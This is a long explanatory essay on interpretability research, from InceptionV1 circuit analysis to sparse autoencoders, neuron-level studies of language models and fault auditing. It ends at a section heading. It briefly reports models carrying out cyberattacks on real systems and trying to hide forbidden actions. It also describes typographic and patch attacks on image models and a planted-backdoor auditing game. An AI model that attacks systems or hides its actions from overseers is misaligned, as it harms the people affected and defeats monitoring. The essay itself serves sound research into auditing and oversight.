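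The newer figure reflects better tools, but it also counts something different. It counts a neuron as clean even if it responds to one thing with positive values and to something unrelated with negative ones. The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researchers ignore it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker responses include other voyages and steam engines. Some of its responses looked unrelated until he realized that it was often predicting "boat" as the next word. His tool had missed this because it analyzed only earlier text.

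Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says not to rely too heavily on the figure. He had removed it from a draft, but early reviewers felt lost without even a rough number. Two papers from November 2026 also report favourable results for language-model neurons: the essay's companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap, from Anthropic.

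### Praise and objections

Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Many hoped that reading a model's neurons would let people find out why AI agents misbehave and stop the misbehavior.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes three other researchers who were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens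 inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing a neuron's main function is very different from understanding how a model works. A label such as "*Titanic*" describes when a neuron is active. Explaining an answer about the ship also requires knowing how thousands of active neurons combine across layers. Cammarata partly agrees. According to *Media Monitor*, he said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

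*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, measures how many neurons act at once in language models. The researchers tested 23 open models, keeping only the most strongly activated neurons for each token and raising the number until the model's error was no more than 2.9% above normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons they had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number they had to keep rose about twentyfold, so someone explaining a single token in the largest model would have many more neurons to consider, even if every neuron were perfectly clear.

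Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with half of Cammarata's conclusion. Language models have neurons in blocks called MLPs, which read from and write to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but argues that in the neurons it would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the savings. On this view, the triangle of cats, cars and lamps was a reasonable idea applied to the wrong part of the network, and finding clean neurons doesn't make the rest of the model easy to interpret.

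testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, admires Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their models, whose designs are secret. The post also recalls that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate how models would behave in new situations. A description based on ordinary text could be accurate for nearly everything a neuron has seen and still miss the case an auditor cares about.

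### How reliable the 2020 evidence was

Olah and colleagues had seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors, but for 4e:55 they offered only generated images and photographs. These two checks were not fully independent, because the network had learned a great deal about cats and dogs from ImageNet, and the photographs came from ImageNet too, which has plenty of both animals. If Cammarata is right, both checks suggested that the neuron responded to the subjects of the pictures when it was responding to their shape.

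The car circuit had better evidence, since anyone can inspect the weights from the car neuron to the supposed dog neurons. The interpretation depended on what the receiving neurons detected and on whether anything later in the network recovered the car. If the neurons were labeled wrongly, a correct reading of the weights would still lead to the wrong conclusion. Circuits research generally runs this risk, because researchers label the neurons first and then use those labels to interpret the weights.

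Olah and colleagues had written that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. By that standard, superposition in the car circuit was an untested guess. They labelled their main claims speculative, but the example became famous long before anyone published the missing half of the circuit or showed that it didn't exist. The loose review process of the Circuits thread probably contributed to this, but the code and the network were public, and outside researchers had six years to check.

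The findings that the team studied carefully have lasted better. Gorton later found curve features in the same layer, and other networks contain high-low frequency detectors with a similar arrangement of weights. Cammarata's essay challenges the explanation of the neurons the team understood least, and its conclusion is closer to the original hope of *Zoom In* than to the pessimism that followed. The team had also generalized from one network, InceptionV1, which they chose partly because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. That could have made them too optimistic about other networks. But if Cammarata's retrained versions hold up, InceptionV1's last layers made neural networks look more tangled than they are.

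## Taking the circuits approach to language models

After *Zoom In*, Olah moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. That December, he and 24 colleagues published their first attempt to find circuits in language models, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). They wanted to do for these models what the Circuits thread had done for InceptionV1. The paper opens with the unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour of large models, and they hoped that reverse engineering might help people anticipate safety problems in future models. They also warned that the approach "needs to be significantly rethought", because language models contain parts unlike anything in a convolutional network.

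### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes a result from the stream and adds it back, so the stream is always the sum of the original vector and the outputs of earlier layers. A final set of weights turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, which often contains about 50,000 tokens. The most likely next tokens get the highest scores.

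The layers come in two kinds. An MLP layer consists of neurons much like those in InceptionV1, and works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a function such as ReLU, and adds its activation times a fixed vector back to the stream. An attention layer consists of heads, which move information between positions. If x_j is the stream at position *j*, a head adds the following to position *i*:

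h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j, with A_ij = softmax_j(x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j).

The attention shares A_ij add up to 1 and cover only the current and earlier positions. W_Q and W_K determine where the head gets information from, while W_V and W_O determine what information it moves and how that information affects the prediction.

### What had no counterpart

In InceptionV1, the weights between two neurons form a small grid with the same layout as the image. Olah and colleagues could look at the 5×5 weights into a curve detector and see a curve. An attention head's weights have no such layout. People can also recognize a picture of a dog at a glance, but to find out what a language-model neuron detects, they have to read many passages and guess what they share. Optimizing an input to activate a neuron is also harder with text.

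The residual stream posed a new kind of problem. In a classifier, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect single neurons to mean something. Nothing comparable acts on the individual numbers in the stream. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The stream is also crowded. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has numbers.

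*Visualizing Weights* had argued that a weight means little until a researcher knows what is at both ends of it, and this lesson carried over to language models. Researchers know what is at both ends of a whole transformer, since tokens go in and scores for tokens come out. Elhage and colleagues trained small models with attention layers but no MLP layers, and multiplied the weights along every path from an input token to a score. In InceptionV1, multiplying weights this way could hide strong effects because of the ReLUs between layers. An attention-only model has no ReLUs, so the products are exact once the researchers fix the attention shares.

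### From lookup tables to induction heads

For a model with one attention layer, the multiplication produces enormous lookup tables. Each head links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next one. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head might raise the score of "mind". Most heads used much of their capacity to copy earlier tokens to places where they might recur. By the researchers' measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did this.

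The tables also predict some odd mistakes. One table pairs the earlier token with the current one, and another pairs it with the next one, so a head that raises the scores of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The mistake is trivial, but someone can find it by reading the weights, without first seeing the model make it. Auditors hope to find more serious faults the same way.

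Each full table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the model to understanding a large database, whose workings are clear but whose contents nobody could hold in mind.

Models with two attention layers learned something more like an algorithm. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. It relies on a first-layer head that gives each position a record of the token before it. In the meaningless sequence "blue nine cat blue", the calculation at the last position looks like this:

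| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Score | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | nine | blue | 5 | 98% |
| 3 | cat | nine | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | blue | cat | 0 | 0.7% |

The induction head compares the current token, "blue", with each record. The scores are made up, with 5 for a match and 0 otherwise, and softmax turns them into shares of attention. Nearly all the attention goes to position 2, the head copies the token there, and the model predicts "nine". A model with one attention layer can't do this, because position 2 would contain "nine" but no information about "blue".

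Since the algorithm doesn't depend on what the words mean, it should also work on gibberish. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right places. Such inputs, like the Clarity team's drawn curves, rarely occur in training data, so the test is better evidence than a collection of typical examples.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that, in large models as well as small ones, induction heads produce much of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt. The team acknowledged that it had been vague about what counted as an induction head. The evidence for large models was also mostly correlational. The heads formed at the point in training when in-context learning suddenly improved.

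*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the claim more directly by setting the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted patterns in made-up sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance, so it probably had some other method as well. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

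There is also a partial theory of how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer moves its weights within only 19 dimensions. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length should make it take about four times as long. The Clarity team never had a comparable theory of how training produced the curve detectors.

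### Neurons that nobody could name

MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues had made little progress with them. Many of the neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

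In 2022 Anthropic's team tried to build a model with clearer neurons. They replaced the usual function in the MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

If four neurons have the values 4, 1, 1 and 1, SoLU changes them to about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. The strongest neuron keeps most of its value and the others drop nearly to zero, which should discourage a model from spreading a feature over several neurons. Members of the team examined 600 neurons from models of up to 50 billion parameters, typically reading 20 passages for each, without knowing which came from SoLU models. They quickly found a clear hypothesis for 60% of the SoLU neurons and 35% of the ordinary ones.

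SoLU models at first performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The team fixed this by rescaling the values after SoLU, but came to suspect that part of the improvement came from superposition returning, because rescaling could let features stored in very small values have an effect again. A researcher who looked only at the easily interpreted neurons might miss these features and overestimate how well the model was understood.

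Bricken and colleagues went further and trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. To see why, suppose four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each have a different correct next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training will therefore produce the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that redesigning language models would not fully solve the problem. The example also weakens the old argument from cats and cars, since a neuron with several meanings isn't by itself evidence of superposition.

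Reading passages by hand was too slow for models with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so in 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI used GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron detected. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages, and the researchers scored how well the predictions matched the real activations. This test is stricter than the Tübingen group's, because the description has to predict the size of each response and not just which of two inputs gets the larger one. Few descriptions predicted the activations well, and the 1.7% that Cammarata reports for 2023 comes from this project.

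### Learning a dictionary of features

If neurons were the wrong units, researchers could try to calculate better ones. Bricken and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of features:

f_i = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)_i, x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i.

Here f_i is the strength of feature *i* and d_i is its direction, a vector of length 1. The other symbols are weights and constants that training adjusts. Training minimizes

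‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activations. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps most features at zero. There can be many more features than neurons, as superposition would require.

The penalty makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of features. If a single feature is present with strength *s* and the autoencoder gives it the value *f*, the loss (s − f)² + λf is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets the value 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 gets the value 0.

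It can also add features that the model doesn't have. In the earlier example with two neurons, a picture of a cat and a car produced the activations (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder can represent this as cat plus car, with a penalty of 2λ, or learn a separate feature for "cat with car", with a penalty of only λ. If such pictures are common, the extra feature lowers the loss, even though the model only has features for cats and cars. So the list of features depends partly on the penalty and on how many features the researchers allow.

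Bricken and colleagues worked on a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. They wanted each feature to have a description that held up on varied and unusual text and matched the feature's effect on later calculations. They compared the first requirement to the standards of causality, generality and purity from the work on curve detectors. The median feature scored 12 on the 14-point scale where the median neuron had scored 0.

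When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity*, it said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, its team trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When the team raised this feature far above its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery and insecure code.

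Changing the feature had the effect expected from its description, which was much stronger evidence than a plausible label. But the list of features was far from complete. The team found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all.

### Tracing a circuit through a large model

A list of features leaves out the connections between them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, tried to trace those connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team trained a model similar to a sparse autoencoder to imitate what the MLP layers add to the stream, using a small number of active features for each token. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, much as the Clarity team had calculated contributions to a curve detector. They kept the largest contributions and drew them as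 a graph.

When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from those to "Austin". The team checked this by replacing the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". If Claude had simply memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, the replacement should not have produced the capital of California. The test resembles removing the detector for right-facing heads from InceptionV1, but is more demanding because the researchers had to predict a new answer, not just which old answers would fail.

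The method gave the team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Each graph covered a single prompt and described a replacement model that imitated Claude imperfectly. The team also took the attention shares as given, as in the 2021 calculations, so the graphs didn't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. Still, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 of a "tantalizing possibility" that interpretability could succeed before AI systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

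### Doubts about learned dictionaries

By then, others were questioning whether autoencoder features described the model well enough. One test is to replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's version of them and measure how much the model's loss, or prediction error, rises. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that this replacement usually made a model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers tended to report the rise in loss, which looked small. But developers spend enormous sums to lower a good model's loss slightly, so a small rise can mean that the autoencoder has dropped much of what the model learned.

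Sparse autoencoders could also appear to work when there was nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) lists them among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, because of faulty statistics, found "activity" that predicted the people's emotions.

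A network with random weights still carries some information about its input, since it gives the same token the same starting vector every time. An autoencoder can therefore pick out recurring words, and its features will look sensible even though the network has learned nothing. This doesn't account for the Dallas experiment, where changing the features changed a correct answer in the predicted way. But researchers learn little from a feature's clear label unless they compare the feature with those from an untrained network. Saliency maps had failed a similar comparison years earlier.

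Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, they expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to work better than other classifiers on unfamiliar data, and mostly found that they didn't. Attempts to make a model forget something also gave poor results. The team thought they had lost months improving how accurately and sparsely autoencoders reproduced activations, without knowing how accurate the autoencoders needed to be.

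In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda said that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations researchers wouldn't have thought of for why a model does something, but that simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. One such tool is the linear probe, a single direction trained on labelled examples. Researchers have kept using autoencoders, and a June 2026 post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still described them as "a valuable tool".

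### The return to neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Researchers had argued for learned features because they believed neurons were too muddled to use. The team traced circuits through the neurons directly, which avoids the imperfect replacement because the neurons are part of the model.

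Goodfire published a larger study in November as a companion to Cammarata's essay. In it, Tigges and colleagues examined an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. They kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts (about 7.8%) and set the others to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss also applies here, but the result suggests that most weak activations matter little.

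They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by circuit, meaning by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this test easy. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, and this repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation could.

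These descriptions work best for the strongest activations, the same pattern the Tübingen group had found when people predicted the activations of units in image classifiers. This limitation may matter less in language models, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%. The Tübingen group did not check whether this is also true of InceptionV1, so it may have asked people to predict activations that hardly matter.

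The 7.8% depends on what one counts, as inneratom-ai found in the 23-model study. The Goodfire team had left untouched a "shared expert" that is active for every token. Including it, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% if all of them compete in one ranking. The number of neurons needed per token rose with size in all four families of models without experts, but by very different amounts:

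| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Shone and Dunlap, in a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model responds to prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about who wrote the Gospel of John. In both cases it raises the score of "John", though the usual test, based on what activates a neuron, would give it two unrelated meanings. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

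In their samples, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

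A neuron could add different concepts on different occasions and still pass, so the first finding is narrower than it may sound. The readings also rely on the J-lens, which translates a model's internal state into the words that state makes more likely. A later version of the J-lens in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) corrects for noise in the original, so some readings may change.

Most of this evidence comes from fairly ordinary text. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns a model has to learn from its prompt, and on prompts designed to break its safety training, and also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Induction heads had passed a test on random tokens in 2021, but their algorithm specifies exactly what they should do with any sequence. An explanation like "detects voyages and steamships"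 is harder to refute because it doesn't specify what a neuron should do with gibberish.

### Giving up on a complete account

In 2019, Olah hoped to translate a whole network into code, and Goh proposed that the translation should match the network's accuracy. Nobody has done this for a useful language model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that they had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Instead, they would choose problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on related tasks they could test on existing models. They didn't rule out that the older goal could work, but it still seemed far away.

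Nanda's main example was an audit of one of Anthropic's models, in which researchers learned something important by subtracting a single vector from the model's activations. They calculated the vector from pairs of prompts and didn't need to analyze circuits. Nanda thought the years of work towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to that success.

The post drew objections from both sides. One commenter argued that planning research around its expected impact drives people away from the most important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their discoveries would be useful. Another, who had left interpretability off a list of unsolved safety problems years before, thought the field should ask why a foreseeable failure had dominated it for so long.

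Anthropic's interpretability team had kept the ambitious goal longer than most. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team had shifted its focus over the past year to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, which made them harder to monitor from outside. They had also misbehaved in ways that needed investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

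One of the newer tools doesn't use circuits at all. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words. The description replaces the list of features in a sparse autoencoder, so a person can read it directly. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, and a description could help the second model even if it were false. Lindsey writes that tools of this kind already support monitors that Anthropic runs, but aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

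Cammarata and Goodfire drew nearly the opposite conclusion in the same few weeks. They argue that if neurons are easy to interpret, researchers can study a network directly, with AI agents doing most of the work, and have a better chance of understanding whole models than they have had for years. Agents could plausibly label every neuron in a large model, but that would leave the harder task of explaining how the neurons combine.

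## Finding a model's faults by looking inside it

An auditor can find faults in a network without a complete account of how it works. Olah had put auditing first among his uses for interpretability, and the group was finding faults in InceptionV1 a year before *Zoom In*. Pictures of what neurons detect were not enough, because an auditor also has to work out which of thousands of neurons matter for a given answer, and where to look when nobody has reported a problem.

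### Which neurons matter for one picture

When InceptionV1 processes a photograph, layer mixed4d alone produces 528 channels at 196 positions, or 103,488 activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pairs each activation with a visualization of its neuron and sorts the pairs by strength. Someone who points at a Labrador's head then sees a floppy ear, a snout and some fur instead of a list of numbers. The paper uses pictures rather than written labels because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear neurons, which differ in the droop and length of the ear, and the word "ear" would hide those differences.

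A strongly active neuron can still have no influence on the answer, so they added attribution. For neuron *i* at position *p* and the score s_k of category *k*, they estimated the neuron's contribution as

a_i(p) · ∂s_k/∂a_i(p),

which is its activation times the rate at which the score rises with it. If a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 3, and each extra unit raises the Labrador score by 0.5, it contributes about 1.5. Adding up all the channels at one position estimates how much that part of the picture mattered. Adding up one channel over all positions estimates how much floppy ears mattered, wherever they were.

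These are straight-line estimates, and they can be badly wrong. For example, if a score is min(1, ear + snout), either part of the dog is enough for a full score. When both are 1, changing either one slightly has no effect, so both get an attribution of 0, even though the score would be 0 without them. Olah and colleagues suspected that none of the available attribution methods was quite right. They trusted the estimates most between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear.

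There was also too much to look at, since many channels affect an answer slightly and checking them all would take hours. The researchers therefore grouped the neurons with non-negative matrix factorization, the kind of technique that Schubert later used on the weights of high-low frequency detectors. They arranged a layer's activations in a table with one row per position and one column per channel, and approximated it as

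A(p, i) ≈ Σ_g S(p, g) · C(g, i),

with no negative numbers allowed. C lists the channels that belong to group *g*, and S gives the places where the group is active. If the ear and fur channels are active together over the dog's head, they can form one group. Six groups would reduce the 103,488 activations in mixed4d to 4,344 numbers. But the approximation loses detail, and the groups fit only the photograph they came from.

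All of this explains how a network handles one picture at a time, so an auditor could find a fault only by choosing a picture that happened to reveal it.

### A map of a million activations

The Activation Atlas, published a year later, gave an overview of a whole layer. Carter and four colleagues made it in five steps:

1. They ran a million random training pictures from ImageNet through InceptionV1. For each picture, they recorded the activations of every channel in the layer at one random position away from the edges. In mixed4c, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
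2. They used UMAP, a program that places similar lists near each other, to lay the million lists out on a flat map.
3. They drew a grid over the map and averaged the lists in each cell.
4. They generated an image to represent each average.
5. They calculated which category each cell supports most, using the kind of attribution described above, and labelled the cell with it.

The fourth step needs a different objective from the one for a single neuron, because the image has to produce a particular mixture of activations. If v is the average for a cell and h is the list of activations that the image produces, the program maximizes

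(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n.

The score is h · v multiplied by the *n*-th power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. Suppose a layer has two neurons and v = (1, 0). An image with activations (3, 4) has a higher h · v than one with (2, 0), although most of its activity is in the wrong neuron. With n = 2, the scores are 1.08 and 2, so the image with the right mixture scores higher.

The map of mixed4c has animal heads in one corner, with fur below them, then legs standing on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, beaches and water. Other regions contain people, text and fruit. The researchers could also filter a map for one category. In mixed4d, the activations that support "fireboat" fall into clusters for windows, cranes and water, and the window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly.

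An atlas can only show activations that occur on the pictures used to make it. If a network misbehaves on one picture in ten million, a random sample of a million will probably contain no example. Even if the sample does contain one, averaging its activations with hundreds of ordinary ones may hide it. Atlases of two slightly different networks are also hard to compare, because similar features end up in different places.

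### Noodles, baseballs and steam locomotives

The atlas was most useful for finding faults when it compared two similar categories. Carter and colleagues plotted each group of activations by how much more it supported one category than the other, and looked for anything that didn't belong.

When the researchers compared what the model associated with "frying pan" and "wok", they noticed noodles on the wok side. They suspected that the training set contained more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the "frying pan" score, though by less than similar changes did in their other examples.

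The "scuba diver" side of a comparison with "snorkel" included a round, shiny, metallic feature that strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using locomotive features to recognize a diver's air tank. In a comparison of the grey whale with the great white shark, one feature seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

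The researchers then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 pictures from the relevant category. The patches changed the model's answer to the intended category for about two pictures in five. Choosing the best of the four corners and the best patch size for each picture raised this to about one in two. The researchers also tested patches of random noise for comparison, since any patch can hide part of the original object.

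Choosing the corner helped only a little, so success probably depended much more on the picture and the patch than on where the patch went. If a patch had an independent 40% chance of working in each corner, at least one of the four corners would work for 87% of pictures, but the actual figure was about 50%.

The result matters because people looked inside a network, predicted a mistake they had not yet seen, and then produced it. Few other findings about InceptionV1 come as close to what an auditor would want. Carter and colleagues didn't present the method as an efficient attack. They tested only one network, many comparisons revealed no useful patch, and patches optimized by a computer work far more reliably.

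Someone could have discovered the noodles just by looking through the training photographs of woks. The baseball is a better example of what looking inside the model can reveal, because baseballs and sharks rarely appear together and the photographs wouldn't suggest a connection. Carter and colleagues called such detectors "multi-use" and thought they responded to things that look alike. Cammarata later explained the neuron for cats and cars in a similar way.

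### A neuron for Spider-Man

The group next used these tools on CLIP, a model that OpenAI had announced in January 2021. CLIP converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and it is trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each category and checks which caption's list is most similar to the picture's.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described neurons in CLIP that respond to a subject in several forms. The best known is a neuron for Spider-Man:

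| What the picture shows | Spider-Man neuron in CLIP | Person neuron in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Responds to the costume and to spiders | Responds to faces |
| Drawing | Responds to comics and spider icons | No significant response |
| Written word | Responds to "spider" | No significant response |

Neuroscientists had reported something similar in 2005, when they found human neurons that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that much of CLIP's early vision resembled what the team had found in other models.

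*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* examined 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and classed 76% as interpretable. Another 18% had several identifiable meanings, and 6% remained unexplained. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%, even if people agreed on which neurons were interpretable. The researchers also had trouble making feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models and didn't know why.

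Several of the neurons reflected prejudices. OpenAI reported a neuron for the Middle East that was associated with terrorism, and one that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, a confusion that had already caused offensive mistakes in other companies' photo software. An auditor could find such an association before a user encountered it, but finding it doesn't show how often it affects CLIP's answers. The absence of a suspicious neuron is also only weak evidence that the model lacks the association. CLIP could often recognize photographs of San Francisco, for example, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron and thought the information must be stored in some other way.

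### The apple labelled "iPod"

An attacker can easily fool a model if its neurons respond to a word as they do to the thing it names. CLIP's finance neuron responds to piggy banks and also to the text "$$$". When the researchers added dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder reported that CLIP also classified an apple as an iPod when someone attached a handwritten note reading "iPod". When the team wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

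This fault mattered more in practice than the baseball in the whale photograph, since anyone with a pen could exploit it. But interpretability deserves only part of the credit for finding it. According to the article's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read. After the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify pictures, he suggested studying attacks based on writing. Chelsea Voss confirmed that these attacks worked and found the examples with real objects. Showing CLIP many photographs with words in them would probably have revealed the problem too. Studying the neurons helped the team explain why it happened and think of the less obvious attack with dollar signs.

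These mistakes also came partly from how people used the model. More carefully worded captions greatly reduced them, which suggests that CLIP can represent an apple with a piece of paper on it. The one-word caption "iPod" may match that picture better than "apple" does, even if neither describes it well.

### The auditing game

In all these cases, the researchers reported the faults they happened to find. Nobody knew how many faults InceptionV1 or CLIP had in total, so the researchers couldn't tell what share the tools had missed. The Clarity team's auditing game was meant to measure that share. In Hubinger's example, one researcher alters a network so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. The auditor receives only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed, without looking at its mistakes.

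The rifle example is harder than it sounds. Suppose the researcher had added a single neuron, so that the score for "rifle" increases by

10 · max(0, dog + cat − 1.5).

A picture of a dog gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. A picture of a cat gives the same result, but a picture of both adds 5 points to the score for "rifle". Attribution on a photograph of a dog would reveal nothing, because making the dog slightly more doglike wouldn't change that score. A feature visualization of "rifle" that started from noise might also miss the change, since neither animal would have any effect until both were fairly clear. Reading the weights would work better, because an auditor who followed the connections back from "rifle" would find a neuron with strong inputs from dogs and cats. Retraining a whole network to make the same mistake would probably spread the change over many neurons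 and make it harder to spot.

Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* explains the rules of the auditing game but gives no results, such as how often the auditor won or how long it took. So the game is evidence of what the team wanted its tools to do, but not of what they could do. It was still a good idea because it made clear when an auditor had failed.

### From a wrong category to a hidden objective

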